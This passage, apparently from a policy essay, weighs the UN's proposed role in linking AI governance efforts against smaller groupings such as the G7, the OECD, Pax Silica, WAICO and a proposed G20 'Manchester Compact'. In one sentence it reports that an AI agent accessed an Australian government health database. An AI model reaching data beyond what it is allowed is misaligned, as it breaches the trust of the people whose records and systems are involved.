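At a press briefing in April 2026, Gill called the coming meeting a "dialogue of dialogues". The existing forums would carry on, and the UN would give them a place to compare what they had learned. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said at the same briefing that it should not duplicate their work. In Geneva, Gill said the aim was "not to harmonize AI governance into a single model" but to build practical bridges between different approaches. He added that the UN's usual multilateral model dates from the 1950s and that AI needs something more horizontal.

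Some of the bodies the UN would connect seem content with this. In a submission before the meeting, the OECD (2026) supported the aim of making governance approaches interoperable and compatible.

More than 3,000 people came to Geneva, including over 60 ministers. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from Gill's office, UN ODET, sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the two co-chairs described in their summary. They are AI's promise for development if countries build capacity as well as access, the need for investment to close divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation because nobody can govern AI alone. The co-chairs include interoperability in the last area, where they call for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives".

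These are the co-chairs' observations, not commitments by the attending states. Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue produce a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism", but none of the four areas includes one.

Costa Rica made a more concrete proposal. It wanted progress on the five items in the table before the next session, in May 2027, and called this "minimum viable interoperability". Chatham House thinks the target is achievable because the items are technical and not openly political. That may be too hopeful about risk classes, since classifying triage software as high-risk also determines how much its makers must spend. Ten months is also short for a task that Infosys could not complete for the word "transparency". A list of agreed terms by May looks feasible,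 but the detailed matching that Ahmed described does not.

The AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which Gill's office opened in Valencia on 28 May 2026, does some of the groundwork. According to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), it studies how countries govern AI and helps them connect their frameworks and put them into practice. Chatham House describes a report in which the Lab reviews existing initiatives and proposes shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. In Geneva, Gill presented the Lab's "pathways" as guideposts rather than a fixed roadmap, so governments don't have to follow them.

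Guterres announced a global fund for AI and a network for building AI capacity at the meeting, among other initiatives that Hickok and colleagues list. Both resemble the Advisory Body's recommendations. They may do more for poorer countries than common terminology would, if donors pay for them.

### Fragmentation inside the UN

One objection to giving the UN this role is that its own work on AI is fragmented. The Advisory Body counted 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI in particular fields, from aviation to copyright. Of these, 23 are binding, but their implications for AI still have to be worked out. It found another 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. UNESCO deals mainly with education and culture ministries, the International Telecommunication Union with telecoms ministries and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries, so one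 country can take several positions on AI in different parts of the UN.

New processes could make this worse. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, told the Geneva meeting that he felt "a bit uneasy". He said that internet governance was unfinished, yet people were already under pressure to design another set of institutions for AI (APC, 2026). He wanted AI governance to learn from the UN's existing digital forums.

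The Advisory Body replies that the many documents show UN agencies responding to a new problem in the fields they know, and that they lack "proper orchestration". A health agency, for example, should write the guidance on AI in hospitals. The proposed office would share information among the agencies, help the UN take a common position, and cost less than separate support for each new body.

This is a fair answer to the charge of duplication, but it doesn't settle whether the UN has enough power to connect these initiatives. Gill's job already includes coordinating the agencies' work on technology, but he has no control over their programmes. If persuasion has not produced a common strategy inside the UN, it is hard to be confident that it will work on the G7 or the EU. But a body that compares rules and publishes the differences does not need authority over anyone. The UN's disorder is therefore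 a strong reason not to make it a regulator, but a weaker objection to the modest role Gill describes.

### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. As of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on which of eight candidates should succeed him (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The UN Charter does not state what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026).

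Gill's post is less secure than the Dialogue because it depends on the new Secretary-General. The Lab and its pathways belong to Gill's office, so they could suffer too. The Dialogue is based on a General Assembly resolution, so a Secretary-General cannot abolish it, although Chatham House warns that a new one could neglect it. An early sign will come in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York at the same time as the states' high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

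## The case for smaller groupings and Gill's replies

Many people want international rules for AI but doubt that 193 governments should write or even coordinate them. Some think small groups are quicker, or that governments with similar values can agree on more. Others point out that a few states hold most of the capability, or that regional bodies understand local needs better. The American government rejects UN governance of AI altogether.

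### Speed

Wendell Wallach told Gill in their 2023 Carnegie Council interview that he would have liked to see AI governance at the UN, but that its slowness made him think people might have to build something outside it. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN must lead, but concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards.

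Wallach has a point about voluntary texts, which small groups can produce quickly. The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and published its code of conduct that October. Guterres convened the Advisory Body in the same month, but the Global Dialogue it recommended first met 33 months later. Small groups lose much of their speed advantage when they negotiate binding rules. The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force two years after it opened for signature, and the EU's high-risk rules will start to apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. UNESCO, by contrast, took two years to get all its members to agree to a voluntary text.

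Gill replied to Wallach that slowness is "a tradeoff that we must embrace". The UN treats states as equals, so every country has a say, and countries that know little about a technology need time to catch up. If like-minded governments talk only among themselves, he said, they leave people behind. He also said the UN does not always have to be slow. Thorough preparation, experts from outside government and flexible use of the UN's procedures can all save time, and a Secretary-General can start work that states take over later.

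The Scientific Panel is the best evidence for this. Its members took office on 12 February 2026 and had a preliminary report ready for Geneva in July. But the panel's findings don't need government approval, unlike the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted six years after Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation that began the discussion. Preparation also costs money, and Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular funding.

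Gill conceded to Wallach that the UN reflects the world of 1945, that the Security Council needs reform, and that the diplomats who negotiate on technology may not consult the ministries that understand it. He also asked how many data scientists the UN has and whether its agencies compete for funding. He acknowledged to Peltz that UN processes can be lengthy while "technology moves fast".

Gill said in TIME that binding norms are hard to negotiate these days but that purely voluntary commitments widen the "accountability gap". This is his most awkward concession, because the connecting layer is voluntary and so would leave that gap open, as would most of the smaller groups.

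### Shared values

Ryan Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, sent Gill a paper just before the Advisory Body began work. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil (2023) argued that a global AI agency would struggle with its members' competing priorities and "divergent political values". China, Russia and the United States can probably agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but governments do not agree on which AI risks matter most. They can fail to resolve even a well-defined problem, such as Nabil's example of lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of the UN expert group that Gill once chaired.

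A vote in November 2026 seems to support him. The General Assembly had adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI without a vote, and Gill told TIME that year that there was "a reasonable degree of optimism" about cooperation. The 2026 vote was on a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The Assembly's Second Committee passed it by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

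The split was about more than whether the UN should have a role. The EU had welcomed the Scientific Panel in February but objected to this draft, partly because it tried to influence a separate UN process before proper discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The vote is therefore better evidence of distrust of the text and its sponsor than of disagreement about AI, though distrust may be just as damaging to a body that works by consensus.

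Shared values do not guarantee agreement either. Nabil noted that the United States and the EU disagree about AI. He also saw a place for the UN in voluntary principles, technical standards and arms control, and thought that voluntary frameworks could help countries without the expertise to write their own policies. He mainly objected to a powerful new agency, which the Advisory Body later decided not to recommend. His objection is weaker against a UN role that only links existing initiatives, because regulators can read one another's test reports without sharing a political philosophy. It is somewhat stronger when regulators try to agree on which uses of AI count as high-risk.

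### Where the capability is

Nabil also argued that a joint AI research centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, might work better among like-minded countries or as a consortium of companies and research institutions, because so few countries have the necessary capability. That capability now looks even more uneven. According to Brookings, the Scientific Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments would cover all but about a tenth of that computing power.

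The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" that existed by early October 2026. No UN process has produced a comparable commitment from the two countries that matter most for advanced AI.

But incidents also happen outside the countries that have the computers. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. A deal between two governments might miss an incident like that unless Australia could report it to them. Other harms may never reach Washington or Beijing. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because their developers trained them on data from rich countries. Gill's point about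 leaving people behind is strongest here, because the excluded countries have information that the others need.

Wallach thought the real power lay with companies that are stronger than all but a few states. Natorski (2025) gives a partial answer in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and civil society groups take part in AI diplomacy, but states still make the decisive choices about agendas, negotiations and implementation. This is true of international texts, most of which are voluntary, but it does not mean that a small state can compel a large AI company to act.

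### Local needs

The best evidence for regional bodies comes from *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. The researchers analysed 327 official documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20. They used a language model for an initial sort by theme, then checked the quotations by hand. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy, but chose different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes, while the African Union wants data sets that reflect African cultures.

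Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that rules can work together without being identical. They also show why local knowledge matters, since rules designed for formal corporations do not fit the 117 million workers in South-East Asia's informal economy.

This is a good argument against a single global rulebook, but Gill does not want one either. It is weaker as evidence that regional governance works, because official documents and press releases record what governments intend, not what happens. Bodies can also agree on themes and still conflict. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data, while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders. If the Nairobi triage company wanted to process Kenyan patients' records in Singapore, APEC's policy might encourage the transfer while the African Union's discouraged it. Also, not all four bodies are regional in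 the usual sense, since China and the United States belong to both APEC and the G20.

Gill told Wallach that it is not enough to "do something nice" in one region if it does nothing for the next billion people to come online in Africa, southern Asia and Latin America. That complaint is fair to make about the European Union, but not about the African Union or ASEAN, which represent many of those people. Regional bodies in the Global South address his concern about fairness better than any other small group does. However, they cannot connect one region's rules to another's on their own, and Turobov and colleagues also end their introduction by asking how different systems can work together.

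### The American objection

The United States formally stated its position in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote, although such appointments can pass without one. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

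The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about the expert Russia nominated. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

American officials repeated the message throughout the year. In June, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had proposed "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue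 "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Kratsios's wording leaves room for talks, and the United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue. But it had already voted against appointing a panel that only assesses research and objected to a Dialogue that cannot negotiate rules. It is hard to see how Gill could limit his plan enough to win American support. China is more receptive, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

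Gill has responded by looking for other leaders. He told Cheney in February 2026 that AI governance was becoming more "member state-owned" and that he hoped many more countries would "lead on some aspect of this". That could work for much of interoperability. The Nairobi company sells to the EU, Japan and the UK, which can all accept its paperwork without US approval. American companies also have to follow the rules of the countries where they sell. It would not work for the most advanced models, because American developers build many of them and other governments have little access to what happens inside the laboratories.

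### Rival blocs and the Manchester Compact

Each of the two AI powers is also building its own group. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and by the following summer its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories. At the group's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

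Neither group has shown much substance yet. At a discussion that Brookings summarised, several participants wondered what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Speakers described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. Many of Pax Silica's signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, but this reason for joining a bloc does not provide a way to govern AI.

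Several participants worried that the two groups would together deepen the division of AI governance into two camps. For now, countries are not treating membership as exclusive. Costa Rica, which proposed "minimum viable interoperability" in Geneva, joined Pax Silica in June. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. A forum that links initiatives is more useful to such countries than one that makes them choose between camps.

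Britain has chosen a third route and plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree to this on 30 November 2026. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover outside safety checks, incident reporting and people's ability to step in, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

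The G20 is a sensible choice for those who think capability matters most, because it includes both the United States and China. It also includes the African Union, which makes it less exclusive than the G7. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact, and roughly half of the UN's members are not represented there, even through the African Union or the EU. Incident reporting is also on Costa Rica's list for May 2027. Without coordination between the two efforts, governments could end up with two incompatible forms for reporting the same accident.

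### The OECD's definition of AI

The best example of interoperability so far is the OECD's definition of an AI system, in which the UN played no part. The OECD's members revised the definition in November 2023. Put simply, it describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The negotiators of the Council of Europe convention adopted the revised definition almost word for word. EU legislators put a close variant into the AI Act, replacing the Commission's original definition, which had relied on a list of techniques.

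A voluntary recommendation, a treaty and a law now use much the same definition. This is a success for a smaller grouping, the OECD, and it came before the UN had agreed to hold a Dialogue. It fits Gill's claim that initiatives become compatible only if someone works to connect them, since the OECD did that work. But it undermines his conclusion that the UN should connect them, because a body can do so without universal membership.

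The example is limited because the three bodies share many members, so many of the same governments were behind each body's definition. A definition also settles only which systems a rule covers, not what their makers have to do. The shared wording still needed interpretation, and in February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on it that nobody outside the EU has to follow. A small group can evidently solve a technical problem for its members, but countries outside it, such as Kenya, had no vote on the wording.

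### The London disarmament talks

Gill's favourite historical example supports his case less than it first appears to. He told TIME that the London talks of the mid-1950s, under Eisenhower and the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin, were a missed chance to prevent the nuclear arms race. He wanted governments to develop "habits of working together" on AI before they faced an equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

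The London talks involved only five countries. Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States met in private as a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission, mostly in London, between 1954 and 1957. In May 1955 the Soviet Union moved much closer to British and French proposals for cutting armed forces and phasing out nuclear weapons. That September the United States suspended its earlier positions, largely because of doubts about whether inspectors could find hidden weapons. The talks ended in 1957 without an agreement.

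So the opportunity that Gill regrets arose among five powers, and there is little reason to think that the UN's full membership would have done better. Progress came only after the Cuban crisis, and from an even smaller group. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in 1963, then opened it to other states. This history supports leaving the negotiating to small groups.

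But a small group is not guaranteed to succeed. The subcommittee included every country that then had nuclear weapons, and it still failed because its members did not trust one another and could not agree on verification. Gill was arguing for cooperation between rivals rather than universal membership, and the example supports that narrower point. The arrangement, in which a few powers bargained and reported to a UN commission, resembles a compromise that several analysts now recommend for AI.

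### Coalitions with the UN as the link

Chatham House sets out this middle position in most detail. It wants smaller coalitions to do the work and the UN to link them. Some coalitions would pool computing power and expertise. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Others would bring together governments, researchers and AI laboratories to write common standards on particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes. Countries outside the coalition could then adopt those standards.

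Chatham House accepts that the UN cannot bind China or the United States or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO. It expects the most progress among countries that are not in strategic competition. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, similarly thinks the UN could at least coordinate agreements in fields such as health and food security, but doubts that it will. One participant in the Brookings discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

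In practice, this is very close to what Gill proposes. He also wants existing initiatives to continue, rejects a single model and hopes that different countries will lead on different subjects. Chatham House wants Gill's office to run the linking work. Gill is somewhat more ambitious, as he told TIME in 2024 that cooperation might restrain competition between the great powers, which Chatham House does not expect.

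The larger difference is over who writes the rules. Countries that adopt a coalition's deepfake standard later will have had no say in it, which is Gill's complaint about the existing clubs. A coalition could avoid this by inviting some of the likely adopters to help with the first draft, though that would slow the drafting somewhat.

More coalitions would also mean more meetings. Although there are many AI forums, Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important ones. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. A government that cannot afford to attend one UN meeting is unlikely to keep up with a dozen coalitions, so it would depend on the UN to tell it what they were doing. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027,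 and states would have to renew that mandate for the link to last.
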